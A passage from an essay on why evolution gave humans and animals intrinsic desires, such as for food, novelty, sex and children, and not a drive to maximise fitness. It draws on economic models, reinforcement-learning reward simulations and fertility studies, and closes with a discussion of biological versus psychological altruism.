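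Selection could have fixed behaviour instead of producing desires, but an inherited rule such as "eat the red berries by the river" is useless in a valley without a river. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, argues that individuals with a utility function (a measure of how much they want each outcome) can adapt quickly when they choose among options whose payoffs they don't know in advance. According to Samuelson and Swinkels, he also recognised the small-sample problem and saw that wanting intermediate things, such as particular nutrients, would reduce it. A forager who likes sweetness learns something from every mouthful and can find out within days which plants in a new valley are worth a visit.

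### How much to like something

A useful liking can still be too strong or too weak. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012), a set of lecture slides, describes this problem in the terms economists use for employers and employees. Natural selection is the "principal", which sets the individual's utility function, and the individual is the "agent", who chooses what to do. Each has only part of the relevant information. The individual can see today's berries, while the inherited likings reflect what happened to thousands of earlier berry-eaters. The comparison is just a convenient way to ask which desires would have spread.

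Samuelson and Swinkels give an exact answer for a creature that makes one choice, such as whether to eat a piece of fruit in a dangerous place. If it eats, it survives to breed with probability *p*, and if it doesn't, with probability *q*. It knows neither number and has to estimate both from what it sees. Let Δ be the true advantage of eating, *p* − *q*, and let δ be the creature's estimate of that advantage. The creature gets one unit of utility from breeding and *y* units from the eating itself, so it eats whenever

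*y* + δ > 0

If *y* is zero, the creature wants only to breed and treats food purely as a means. If *y* is positive, it also likes eating for its own sake. The value of *y* that gives the creature the best chance of breeding satisfies

E(Δ | δ = −*y*) = 0

The creature is undecided when its estimate δ equals −*y*, and the equation requires eating and not eating to be equally good on average in those cases. If eating were better, a slightly stronger liking for it would improve the creature's chances by tipping it into eating, and if eating were worse, a slightly weaker liking would improve them by tipping it into not eating. A creature that wants only to breed is therefore the best design only if the two options really are equal on average whenever it judges them equal.

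One of their examples can be read as being about hunger. The chance *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the creature sees it exactly. Going without food always leaves a one-in-three chance of breeding, but the creature's estimate of this chance, *q*, is a random number between 0 and 1. Its estimate averages a half, so it worries too little about hunger. When it judges the two options equal, eating is actually better by 1/6 on average, and the best value of *y* is 1/3. Under these assumptions, a creature that wants only to breed succeeds 50% of the time. One that also likes eating to the right degree succeeds 52.5% of the time, and one that knew the true probabilities would succeed 55.6% of the time. The liking makes up for a little under half of what the creature loses through ignorance.

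Selection could instead have improved the creature's estimates, but Samuelson and Swinkels assume that it cannot do this separately for every situation, and that the creature must use one rule to turn what it sees into estimates. When situations vary, any one rule will be wrong in most of them, and then some liking or aversion helps. Their argument depends almost entirely on this assumption. They accept that if selection could give a creature perfect judgement in every situation, the best desire would be simply to maximise descendants. The assumption is extreme as stated, since people do reason differently about different things, but the argument only requires that judgement be coarse compared with the variety of situations people meet.

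The model also implies that the strength of a desire depends on the creature's error in close cases and need not match the value of the desire's object. Suppose that the true advantage of an action is on average *a* + *b*δ, so that *b* measures how good a guide the creature's estimate is. The best *y* is then *a*/*b*. With *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0.5, the best *y* is 0.2, which a moderately strong belief can outweigh. With *b* at 0.05, it is 2, and since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, no belief could stop the creature from acting. Samuelson and Swinkels compare this with blinking, which people can put off for only a few seconds. Hardly anyone ever has good evidence that not blinking would be wise. At the other extreme, a creature that fully understands an action's consequences needs no separate liking for the action, so someone who likes fruit and knows how to reach it doesn't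 also need to enjoy climbing.

The best strength of a desire for the same food can depend on whether the food is within reach. A hunter who thinks a trip too dangerous is probably right, because hunters can learn the current hazards. Someone who thinks food is too plentiful to need eating now may well be wrong, because many good years do not rule out a famine in the next. The desire to eat should therefore override judgement less in deciding whether to hunt than in deciding whether to eat food already at hand. In one worked case, the best design adds 1/8 for eating in either situation and subtracts 1/4 for leaving available food uneaten, so the total push towards eating is three times as strong when food is present as before the hunt.

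This resembles temptation and explains why someone who wants to eat less sugar might keep cake out of the house. On this account, the conflict between the plan and the craving could have been useful to our ancestors, and is not simply a fault that appeared with modern food. Samuelson and Swinkels rely on everyday examples, such as cashews on the coffee table, and don't measure anyone's desires or fitness, so they show how temptation could have evolved but not that it did so this way.

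Samuelson and Swinkels show why a creature that wants offspring should also want food for its own sake, and they do not show that it should lack a desire for offspring. The creature in their model still gets a unit of utility from breeding, and they point out that removing this could only make it worse off. But the desire for offspring is useful only as far as the creature can tell how its choices affect breeding. In another of their examples, the creature's information about an option is worthless and the option is good on average. The best liking for the option is then so strong that the creature always takes it, and its desire to breed makes no difference to what it does. Selection can neither build nor preserve a desire that never changes behaviour, and the forager with the berries is close to the position of the creature in this example.

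### Searching for the best reward

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tested a similar idea by simulation. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring it the most reward, a number it receives at each step. Programmers usually attach the reward to the result they want. Singh and colleagues instead scored each simulated creature's life by one measure, which they called fitness, and let the creature learn from a separate reward. They then searched for the reward that produced the fittest creatures. It is doubtful that such a simple learner wants anything, but its reward determines what it learns to seek, as liking does for the forager.

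A creature learns from a reward *r*, and *F*(*h*) is its fitness after *h*, everything that happens to it. The best reward is the *r* that gives the highest expected *F*(*h*) across the environments the creature might be born into. Fitness itself is one of the candidate rewards, so the best reward must do at least as well as fitness. It can do better only if the creature learns imperfectly.

In the hungry-thirsty experiment, the creature lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps it could pass through. One corner had food and another had water. These corners differed between environments but stayed the same throughout a creature's life. Eating relieved hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added one point of fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty creature could not eat, and after a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each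 step. The creature therefore had to keep going back to the water to eat much.

Singh and colleagues let the reward depend only on whether the creature was hungry and whether it was thirsty. They tried 3,240 ways of assigning numbers between −1 and 1 to the four combinations, with lifetimes of 75,000 steps. This was the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

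A reward based on fitness alone would ignore thirst, so the two numbers in each row would be the same. The best reward was different. When the creature was hungry, which was nearly always, being thirsty cost it an extra 0.04. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one included some such penalty for thirst, and performance peaked at about 0.04. Rewards that made relief from thirst too attractive produced creatures that were seldom thirsty but ate too little. (In the bottom row thirst pays more, but creatures spent so little time there that the researchers set those cases aside.)

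The penalty helps because it gives the creature an immediate reason to drink. Without it, the creature has to discover that drinking now lets it eat later, in another room. The reward builds in the fact that thirst gets in the way of eating, which is true in every environment, and leaves the creature to learn where the water is. Similarly, selection gave foragers a taste for sugar, and each forager learns where sweet things grow.

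A second experiment produced something like play. The creature could open boxes, which could contain food that escaped unless the creature ate it in the step after opening the box. In one version there was no food during the first half of a life of 20,000 steps, so nothing the creature did could add to its fitness during that time. The researchers searched 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a hungry creature a slightly higher reward when a box was half open (−0.01) than otherwise (−0.05). Creatures with this reward spent the first half of their lives running between the boxes and opening them, and when food appeared they were ready to eat it. Creatures with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

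Real animals also explore for no immediate benefit. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a 2010 follow-up, Singh, Lewis and colleagues recount that hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to do it. Monkeys will press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. An older theory held that animals learn to value such things because they have led to food or relief from pain. But a reward learned that way stops motivating an animal unless it keeps leading to food or relief, whereas animals go on exploring without either. Children also begin exploring too soon after birth to have learned its benefits. The desire to explore passes the test for an intrinsic desire, because the behaviour continues when the supposed further goal is gone. Much the same is true of taste, because animals prefer some foods to others from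 early infancy and will eagerly eat food that meets no apparent bodily need.

The most striking comparison in the follow-up involves a simulated bird that lived among three dead-end corridors, one of which had a worm at its far end. The bird could not see the worm until it reached it, and when it ate one, the next appeared in one of the other two corridors. The bird planned carefully, but its model of the world left out where it had already looked, so it expected food where it had found food before. The table gives the average number of worms eaten in a life of 10,000 steps.

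| What the bird's reward was for | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating worms (fitness) | 1.09 |
| Nothing, so that it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating worms, and mostly doing what it had not done lately | 408.7 |

A bird that cared only about fitness did far worse than one that cared about nothing, because its plans kept leading it back to the wrong place. A bird with a strong taste for novelty kept searching. The best reward gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of only 0.147.

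Like the creature in the economists' model, the best learners in all these experiments also received a reward for fitness. This was easy to arrange because fitness here meant meals, which the creature noticed at once and could have many times in its life. Singh and colleagues suggest that the equivalent for a real animal might be a unit of reward at each birth, and add that even sex is only a predictor of evolutionary success. A human mother would receive the birth reward only a few times, and the first would come after she had already made many of the choices that mattered. The simulations therefore support the claim that limited learners do better with desires for other things, but the case for leaving out a desire for fitness altogether still depends on how late and rare the signals of fitness are.

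Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, asked how good a learner has to be before it no longer needs the extra desires. This time the bird could see the worm, which was never more than eight steps away, and they varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan. A bird that planned no steps ahead moved at random whatever its reward. A bird that planned eight or more did as well as possible when rewarded only for eating worms. For birds between these two extremes, a taste for novelty helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two steps further.

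### Why there is no override

Humans can plan much further ahead than other animals, learn from other people's lives and recognise when a craving has stopped doing them good. Once our ancestors could reason in this way, why did selection not add a desire for fitness that would override the older drives whenever they failed to promote it?

Buller raised a version of this question in the essay that Hagen reprints, as part of his case against unconscious reproductive motives. Defenders of such motives might say that the motives often go unfulfilled because they depend on specialised mechanisms, which misfire in surroundings they did not evolve for. Buller replies that the mind must also contain some general-purpose reasoning. If the specialised mechanisms kept failing, selection would surely have favoured minds that switched to this reasoning, and people with hidden reproductive goals would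 then pursue them with all their intelligence. People don't do this, so defenders have to suppose that the mind hides these goals from its own best reasoning, and they have to explain why selection would have favoured that. They also can't easily say that the right mutations never occurred, because they assume everywhere else that selection finds good designs.

The argument is effective against hidden goals, but it also raises a difficulty for Buller. If handing control to a reasoner that pursued fitness would surely have been an advantage, selection should have produced both the reasoner's control and its goal, and people would now seek fitness openly. They don't, so either the advantage was smaller than he assumes or something prevented this from evolving.

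Hagen answers that general-purpose adaptations can't exist, because selection only builds mechanisms that do particular jobs. But he allows that one of these jobs may be to set priorities, such as running from the tiger before eating the fruit. A mechanism that ranked options by how many grandchildren they were likely to produce would be just as specialised, so his answer doesn't rule out an override.

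He makes a better point elsewhere in his reply, though he overstates it. He says nobody can maximise their current fitness because nobody can compute it, since it can't be known until later. But a farmer can plan for a good harvest without knowing what it will be, by estimating it well enough to choose between fields. A couple deciding whether to use contraception can estimate the effect on their number of children very well, while a forager deciding whether to eat some berries can hardly estimate it at all. An override would have helped our ancestors only if enough of the decisions that mattered to them were like the couple's.

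An override changes what a creature does only when its reasoning and its drives disagree, so its reasoning has to be reliable in those cases, not just overall. Suppose that following reason against a drive gains *G* when the reasoning is correct and loses *L* when it is mistaken. The override then helps on average only if the reasoning is correct in more than *L*/(*G* + *L*) of the disagreements. A forager who reasons that food is plentiful and ignores a craving may save an hour's climb, but may starve if the reasoning is wrong. If the loss is nine times the gain, the reasoning has to be right in more than 90% of these cases.

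To pursue fitness directly, a creature also has to plan far enough ahead. The bird in the corridors needed to plan only eight steps, but a person who wants descendants has to plan across decades while competing with other people who are also planning. Singh and colleagues observe that a reward for fitness alone would have been enough for their box-openers if they had lived long enough in an unchanging world and their learning method were guaranteed to find the best behaviour eventually. Even then, the fitness they lost while learning would count against them.

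Even a desire for fitness that reliably overrode the older drives would add little if those drives rarely led people to act against their fitness. People could already use reasoning to satisfy the older drives. Someone who craves honey can use all their intelligence to find the hive and deal with the bees, and in ancestral conditions the honey was usually good for them. The small benefit of a desire for fitness would have had to outweigh the burden of any extra reasoning power it required. Samuelson and Swinkels note that the human brain already uses an unusual amount of energy, and that it makes birth more dangerous and childhood longer.

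Automatic responses can also override conscious thought. Samuelson and Swinkels cite the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux on responses to danger, such as freezing, which selection has taken out of conscious control because they have worked for so long. Samuelson and Swinkels also argue that a person's cravings are evidence about what promotes fitness. Pregnant women develop a distaste for some foods that contain toxins able to reach the fetus, and scientists only recently understood why, so even a woman who cared only about having descendants would have done well to trust her nausea over her reasoning.

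Conditions now favour an override more than they used to. Sugar is cheap, and most people know that too much of it is bad for them. Samuelson and Swinkels give the urge to put on twenty pounds before winter as an example of an inherited urge that people should now ignore. But selection would need time to respond. A heritable desire for fitness with an advantage of 2.5% would take about 370 generations to spread from 1% of the population to 99%, as the food preference did. Even with an advantage of 50%, it would take about 23 generations, or nearly 600 years. Modern knowledge of nutrition is only a few generations old, so the absence of such a desire today is no evidence against selection favouring it in present conditions.

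## Sexual desire and the wish for children

Reliable contraception is a good test of what people want from sex. It prevents conception and changes little else, so anyone who wanted sex only as a means to children should have no interest in sex with contraception. Most people remain interested, but they may still want children, because the desire for sex and the desire for children are separate. Phrases like "the reproductive drive" lump both together with attachment to a partner and care for children already born.

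| | Proposed function | What the person wants | What happens with contraception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire for sex | Conception | Sex with someone attractive | It continues, usually without conception |
| Attachment to a partner | Cooperation in raising children, who depend on adults for many years | The affection and loyalty of a particular person | It continues, even in couples who never have children |
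| Wish to have children | Disputed: perhaps to time births well, perhaps none | A child to bring up | It has much more influence on whether and when a child is born |
| Care for children already born | The survival and success of offspring | The welfare of particular children | It continues, and can be a reason to have fewer |

For most of human history, people who wanted sex and cared for the babies that followed would have left descendants whether or not they had wanted babies beforehand. Wanting children still made some difference, since couples could abstain or space births by long breastfeeding. But it mattered less than it does now, so selection for it was probably weaker.

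Sexual desire responds to features that correlated with fertility in the past. Symons argues that selection could not have enabled men to detect a woman's age directly, only to respond to visible features that correlated with age. He adds that women in societies with contraception look young for much longer than ancestral women did. Men respond to that youthful appearance, and a man who learns that a woman is on the pill does not usually find her less attractive.

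### Status, sex and children

High status has often brought men more children. Kanazawa (2003), in *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, credits Moulay Ismail, an emperor of Morocco, with at least 1,042. If men in industrial societies wanted wealth and status for the sake of descendants, those who gained them should use them to have large families. Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, collected evidence that they did not. Kanazawa reports from this evidence that higher-class couples in England and Wales had fewer surviving children, and that rich and prominent men in the United States and Japan had no more than the average for their generation. Vining found that higher status went with more children only among people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when fertility was rising, and these were the people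 sociobiologists most often cited.

Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, replied that status might still bring men more sex, and that only contraception and monogamy stopped the sex from producing more children. To test this, he estimated how many conceptions each man's sex life would have caused without contraception. If a man has sex with a partner *k* times in some period, and each act has a probability *p* of causing conception, the chance that she conceives is

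1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Adding this up over all his partners gives his potential conceptions. Suppose *p* is 0.03. A man who has sex 100 times with one partner has 0.95 potential conceptions, and a man who has sex ten times with each of ten partners has 2.63. The number of partners matters more than the number of acts, because a woman who is already pregnant can't conceive again.

Among the men in Pérusse's survey in Quebec, status did not correlate with the number of children they actually had (*r* = 0.00, allowing for age) and correlated weakly with potential conceptions (*r* = 0.16). Among unmarried men in their thirties, the correlation with potential conceptions was 0.63. Pérusse writes that status accounts for as much as 62% of the variation in potential fertility, but that figure is a maximum, and the correlation of 0.16 for the men as a whole accounts for less than 3%. He also describes his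 sample as representative. Kanazawa objects that students at two universities found the 433 participants among their acquaintances, and that some of the groups Pérusse analysed had only 8 or 14 members.

Kanazawa repeated the test with the General Social Survey, a large national survey of American adults. Among 3,181 men, higher income was associated with more partners since the age of 18 and more sex in the past year, after controlling for age, race, religion and marriage. The link with partners was weak, and income and the other factors together explained only 4% of the variation. In a larger group of 12,084 men, income had a very slight negative correlation with the number of children (−0.02).

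Kanazawa concludes that richer men would still have more children without contraception, which he thinks men's brains have difficulty comprehending. The claim about comprehension is strange, because men who use condoms generally know what condoms do. They want sex and are happy to do without conception. The claim about richer men assumes that people would have had the same sex lives without contraception, but much of this sex surely took place only because pregnancy was unlikely.

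Having many partners no longer brings people more children on average. Andersson, Jalovaara and colleagues (2023), in *A matter of time*, used population registers to follow 219,086 Finns, born between 1969 and 1972, to the age of 46. Whether someone had ever lived with a partner made a large difference to how many children they had. Among those who had, people with more than one partner had fewer children on average than people with one, except among men in the lowest quarter of incomes, where those with more than one had more. People who spent more years living with a partner also had more children, especially men. Some couples no doubt stay together because they have children, so the extra years together need not be the cause of the extra children.

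The relationship between income and number of children has also changed since Vining wrote. Kolk (2023), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, added up the lifetime working incomes of Swedes born between 1940 and 1970. Richer men had more children in every cohort. Among women, the relationship was negative in the oldest cohorts and gradually became positive, though with benefits such as parental leave excluded, it became positive only for those born in the 1970s. Hopcroft (2022) found that American men with higher incomes had more children and women with higher incomes had fewer, even when she excluded childless people.

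*The reproductive ecology of industrial societies (2016)* notes that researchers have used the old negative association as evidence that humans are maladapted to industrial life. This is a poor argument, because the same reasoning would wrongly imply from the new Swedish figures that Swedes had become better adapted or had started to want descendants. Among women the association reversed within about thirty years of births, far too fast for selection to have changed their motives. Kolk's *Income and fertility* attributes much of the positive relationship to the low incomes of people without children, who may increasingly be unable to find a partner or afford a family.

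The size of rich people's families is better evidence about motives. In Kolk's data, lifetime incomes were highest among people with two to four children, and fewer than 1.5% of the population had five or more. Many of the richest Swedes could have afforded twice as many children as they had.

### Small families as an investment

Small families are now common in most of the world. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the global average at about 2.25 children per woman, with more than half of all countries below 2.1, roughly the level needed for a population to replace itself. South Korea's figure for 2024 was 0.75.

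Those who think people seek fitness can reply that having few children may increase fitness in the long run, since two well-educated, well-off children might eventually produce more descendants than five poor ones. Several theoretical models suggest that this could happen, but testing it requires records covering several generations.

In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) studied 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929 and traced their descendants to the end of 2009. To estimate a person's fitness, they multiplied the number of further children each living descendant could expect to have by that descendant's relatedness to the person (a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild and so on), then added up the results.

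Growing up in a small family did help children succeed. People from families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families of seven or more. They were also more likely to go to university, and earned more. Most of these advantages persisted more weakly among their grandchildren, and they were greatest in families that were already well off.

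The advantages didn't lead to more descendants. People who had more children also had more grandchildren and higher estimated fitness, and the relationship was nearly linear across all family sizes. Cohort members had 1.7 children on average, and nothing suggested that this or any other moderate number was best for fitness.

Goodman and colleagues' study was observational, so the couples who had six children may have been those best able to cope with six, and other couples might not have done as well. The cohort also comes from one part of a country with an unusually generous welfare state. But these differences would have to be very large for 1.7 children to be the best number for fitness.

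Concern for children's prospects better explains small families. Goodman and colleagues describe the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's theory that people evolved to seek wealth and status and to limit their families to achieve this. In the past this usually left them with more surviving children, because poverty killed many. In a rich country almost every child survives, but parents still want each child to do well, which now takes years of expensive education. Because they care about the children they have or expect to have, they stop having children sooner than would maximize their fitness.

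Parents might stop at two because they want a few children who do well, or because they want fitness and believe that small families leave more descendants. Showing them the Uppsala results would distinguish these motives. Parents who wanted fitness would start planning a third and fourth child, while the others would have no reason to change their plans.

### Unused chances to reproduce

Buss asked why, if men had fitness as a goal, they were not all lining up to donate to sperm banks. Donation removes most of the usual reasons for not having another child. The donor doesn't have to pay for the child or bring it up, and some banks pay him.

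The small number of sperm donors is weak evidence by itself, because banks reject many applicants, many countries limit how many families one donor can help, and demand for donated sperm is limited. But men who put reproduction above everything else would compete fiercely for the available places, offer to pay, and travel to another clinic when one reached its limit. Very few men do anything like this, though most know that sperm banks exist.

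Few men donate to sperm banks, which is strong evidence that reproduction is not the overriding goal of most men, but much weaker evidence that they don't care at all about having genetic descendants. A man might like the idea of having descendants and still decide against donating because his wife objects, because the process embarrasses him, or because he would hate to have a child he didn't know. The last reason suggests that he wants to be a father to his children, which a sperm bank can't offer.

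Fathering many children is also difficult to interpret. In 2023 a court in The Hague ordered a Dutch sperm donor who had fathered at least 550 children to stop donating. His fitness must be among the highest of any living person, yet he said he donated to help people who could not otherwise have children. He may or may not have been right about his own motives, and we can't tell from the number of children he fathered.

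Buller, in the essay that Hagen reprints, similarly asks why women don't forget their pills more often if they have an unconscious goal of reproducing. They do forget them fairly often. American health authorities estimate that about 7 in 100 women who rely on the pill become pregnant in a year, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 who take it perfectly. But people also forget blood pressure tablets, so this gap would support a hidden reproductive motive only if women forget the pill more often than other daily tablets that matter as much to them. Even then, the motive would be too weak to stop the pill from working for most women in most years.

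Sterilisation works without anyone having to remember to use contraception. People who choose it often have children already and have decided they want no more. Their choice makes sense if they wanted two or three children to bring up, but not if they wanted as many descendants as possible.

### Ovulation and "good genes"

Some researchers have looked for reproductive goals in the timing of women's desires. A woman can conceive on only about six days of each menstrual cycle. According to one hypothesis, ancestral women did best if they kept a reliable partner to help raise their children but on fertile days were drawn to men with signs of good genes. Baker and Bellis reported that women were more likely to have sex with someone other than their partner around ovulation. They took this as evidence of an unconscious motive to obtain better genes than the partner could supply.

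Laboratory studies in the late 1990s seemed to support the hypothesis. Steven Gangestad and Randy Thornhill asked women to smell T-shirts that men had slept in, and found that women on fertile days preferred the shirts of men with more symmetrical bodies. Ian Penton-Voak and colleagues found that women preferred more masculine faces on fertile days than at other times. But many of the early studies had few participants, and researchers had a lot of freedom to decide which days counted as fertile. Two 2014 reviews that pooled the evidence disagreed about whether preferences shifted at all.

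Larger studies have since tested the same women repeatedly. Benedict Jones and colleagues (2018) measured hormones in the saliva of 584 women over several weeks and found no compelling evidence that their liking for masculine faces changed with their hormones. Julia Jünger and colleagues (2018) showed images of men's bodies to 157 women at different points in their menstrual cycles. On fertile days the women found men's bodies more attractive in general but showed no special preference for masculine ones.

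Ruben Arslan and colleagues (2021) collected more than 26,000 diary entries from 1,043 women, some of them on hormonal contraception, which prevents ovulation. They published their predictions in advance. Women with natural cycles felt more sexual desire on fertile days, both for their partners and for other men. The original hypothesis implies that desire for other men should rise most in women with unattractive partners, but the diaries didn't show this.

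There is good evidence that women's sexual desire rises around ovulation, but only poor evidence that it shifts towards men with supposed signs of good genes. Some supporters of the shift hypothesis still dispute how the larger studies measured men's attractiveness and women's fertility.

Even if the shift is real, it shows only that hormones affect which men a woman finds attractive. As with the preference for symmetrical bodies, finding a man attractive is not the same as wanting his genes for a child.

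A woman who wanted her lover only for his genes would see no point in sleeping with him if they used a condom, and would lose interest if she learned that he had had a vasectomy. A woman who simply found her lover attractive might be relieved to learn of the vasectomy. The ovulation studies measure attraction, so even perfect data from them could not distinguish between these two women.

### Wanting a child

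Many people want children, and this wish is distinct from sexual desire. Brase and Brase (2012), in *Emotional Regulation of Fertility Decision Making*, studied "baby fever", which they describe as a visceral physical and emotional desire to have a baby. They compared three explanations. People might learn the desire from what society expects of men and women. It might be a by-product of the tenderness adults feel towards any baby. Or it might be an adaptation, an emotional signal that now would be a good time to have a child.

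According to a summary on the therapy website GoodTherapy, both men and women reported a desire for children, which was stronger in women and quite different from the desire for sex in both. Gary Brase told Live Science that women feel it less often as they get older and as they have children, while men tend to feel it more often with age. These findings rely on self-reports, so social expectations may have influenced people's answers as well as the desire itself.

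Men's longing for a baby often comes late. *Baby longing and men's reproductive motivation* (Rotkirch, Väisänen and colleagues, 2011) found that about one man in three first felt it only when already trying to have a child. Men also said that it led to a child less often than women's longing did. The longing was unrelated to men's education or economic position. If it signalled that they could now afford to raise a child, one might expect it to be more common among men with more money.

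Many people seem to have an intrinsic desire for a child. They expect a child to cost a lot of money and disrupt their sleep, and still want one. Some adopt. Others use donated eggs or sperm, so that only one parent, or neither, is genetically related to the child. They want a child to love and bring up, and they can have one without passing on their genes.

Other people will accept only a child who is genetically theirs, and some go through years of fertility treatment to have one. Of all ordinary motives, this comes closest to a desire for fitness. It may partly be a wish for pregnancy, for a child who looks like them, or for a family line that continues. But even someone who wants a genetic child for its own sake usually wants one, two or three. Brase reports that women's desire for a child fades as they have children. In the Uppsala data, however, fitness kept rising with every additional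 child. A person who wanted fitness itself would want a fifth child about as much as a second, and would count nieces and nephews too.

Contraception has probably made the wish for children more important to selection. Before it, people who wanted children and people who didn't may have had similar numbers of them, because sex led to babies either way. Now those who don't want children can easily avoid having them. If differences in the wish are partly genetic, the genes of people who want more children should become more common.

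A rough calculation shows how fast this could happen. Suppose that adults have 1.7 children on average, with a variance of 2. Large families contribute more children to the next generation, so the average child comes from a family larger than 1.7:

1.7 + 2/1.7 ≈ 2.9

The average child's parents therefore had about 1.2 more children than the average adult. If children genetically inherited a tenth of this difference, average family size would rise by about 0.12 children in one generation, all else equal. Jason Collins and Lionel Page (2019) added inherited differences in fertility to population forecasts. In their model, birth rates in rich countries recover because children from large families make up a growing share of the population.

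The forecast depends on how strongly people resemble their parents in the number of children they have, and in Uppsala the resemblance was very weak. People from families of seven or more had only 0.05 standard deviations more children than people from families of one or two, and the 95% interval included zero. Large families can also pass on a religion or a way of life that favours having children, which would produce the same pattern without any genetic change. Goodman and colleagues had no genetic data, so they couldn't separate genetic from cultural inheritance.

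If selection of this kind is under way, it favours any heritable trait that leads to larger families today. That could be a stronger longing for babies, but it could also be a dislike of contraception or a tendency to have children early. Goodman and colleagues note that studies of modern populations have fairly consistently found selection for having a first child at a younger age. People could inherit any of these tendencies and have more children without wanting descendants for their own sake.

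## Altruism in genes and altruism in motives

The word "altruism" can describe what a behaviour does for a creature's genes or the motive behind it, and people confuse these meanings in two ways. Some argue that kindness must be disguised self-interest because selection favours whatever spreads a creature's genes. They doubt that selection could have led parents to care about their children for the children's own sakes, as parents seem to do when they stop at two because they want those two to do well. Others look at bees that die defending the hive and conclude that nature is full of unselfish creatures.

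Biological altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's own reproductive success and raises another's, and it doesn't require a mind. Psychological altruism is an intrinsic desire for another's welfare, regardless of how acting on it affects anyone's reproduction. A sterile worker ant that spends her life tending the queen's young is a biological altruist, but presumably she has no desires about anyone's welfare. A father who sits up all night with his sick daughter because he wants her to get better is a psychological altruist but not a biological one, because keeping her alive raises his own reproductive success. A couple who adopt an unrelated child instead of having their own may be both.

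### Two mistaken inferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* quotes the biologist Michael Ghiselin: "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed". Richard Dawkins's phrase "the selfish gene" encourages the same thought. If a woman helps her sister because genes for helping sisters have spread, her kindness may look like a trick that benefits her genes.

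Genes have no motives, so calling a gene selfish only means that it became common because its effects helped it spread. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* points out, biologists can explain any trait that evolved by natural selection this way. If such an explanation made a behaviour selfish, only behaviour that could not evolve by natural selection would count as altruistic. The word "altruistic" would then no longer distinguish a mother who loves her child from one who pretends to.

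The inference is another case that infers a motive from a function, and it arrives at the wrong motive. A woman's sister and nieces carry copies of her genes, so if she somehow took on her genes' "interests", she would want her nieces to have children. She would not be selfish in the usual sense, because she would not particularly want comfort or pleasure for herself.

Favours between unrelated animals can also seem self-interested. A vampire bat dies if it goes more than a couple of days without food, and bats that have found food often regurgitate blood for group members that have not. They are more likely to share with bats that have recently shared with them. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers explained how such behaviour could evolve. The helper gives up a little now and gains more later, when the other animal returns the favour. Trivers called this reciprocal altruism, but it isn't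 altruism in the biological sense, because it raises the helper's reproductive success over its lifetime.

This too explains only why the behaviour spread. Trivers also described large reef fish that let small fish clean their mouths. If a predator attacks during a cleaning, the large fish waits for the cleaner to swim out before it flees, although it could escape sooner by swallowing the cleaner. Waiting benefits the large fish because the cleaner survives to clean it again, but the large fish need not foresee this. Similarly, people may have evolved to form friendships because friends returned favours, and still want their friends to be well for the friends' own sakes.

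The opposite inference, from biological altruism to kind motives, also fails. The long-tailed tits that feed other birds' chicks respond to calls and to the loss of their own nests, and nobody has shown that they want the chicks to thrive. Even in people, a sacrifice can have a selfish motive. A soldier who volunteers for a dangerous mission because he wants glory, and dies saving his comrades, has lowered his own reproductive success and raised theirs.

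Some philosophers think the origin of a desire still affects whether it is fully altruistic. In *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism*, Piccinini and Schulz distinguish "classical" altruism, in which the desire to help exists at least partly for the other's sake, from "nonclassical" altruism, in which it exists for the helper's. They argue that selection favours the classical kind when the desire to help is reliably useful across generations, so that nobody needs to learn it. It favours the nonclassical kind when individuals benefit from learning the desire. On their view, a desire acquired through reward is partly egoistic even if it is now intrinsic.

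Suppose a girl's parents praise her whenever she shares her toys, and she comes to want her little brother to be happy. The praise explains how she got the desire. If the praise stops and she still wants him to be happy, she wants it for its own sake. Piccinini and Schulz's distinction may be useful for explaining how such desires arise, but "taint" is a misleading word for something that is only part of a desire's history.

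### What selection favours in social games

Economists and biologists use games to study how helping evolves, with payoffs counted in offspring. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to help the other. In this version, each player starts with a payoff of 1, and helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. The table gives a player's own payoff.

| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
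|---|---|---|
| Player helps | 3 | 0 |
| Player refuses | 4 | 1 |

A player gets 1 more by refusing than by helping, whatever the partner does. But each player gets 3 if they both help and only 1 if they both refuse.

Suppose first that each creature inherits a fixed move. If partners meet at random, helpers and refusers are equally likely to meet a helper, so refusers do better by 1 and helping dies out. If helpers meet only helpers, they get 3 while refusers get 1, and helping spreads. More generally, let *r* be the probability that a helper's partner is a helper, minus the probability that a refuser's partner is a helper. Helpers then do better than refusers by 3*r* − 1, so helping spreads when *r* is above 1/3. This is Hamilton's rule with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that kinship is only one way to bring helpers together. A gene that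 made animals both helpful and fond of a particular feeding ground would also bring them together.

However, people choose according to their desires rather than inheriting fixed moves, so a better model would let the desires evolve. In such models, each player inherits a preference that determines their choice, and the payoffs determine how many offspring inherit the preference.

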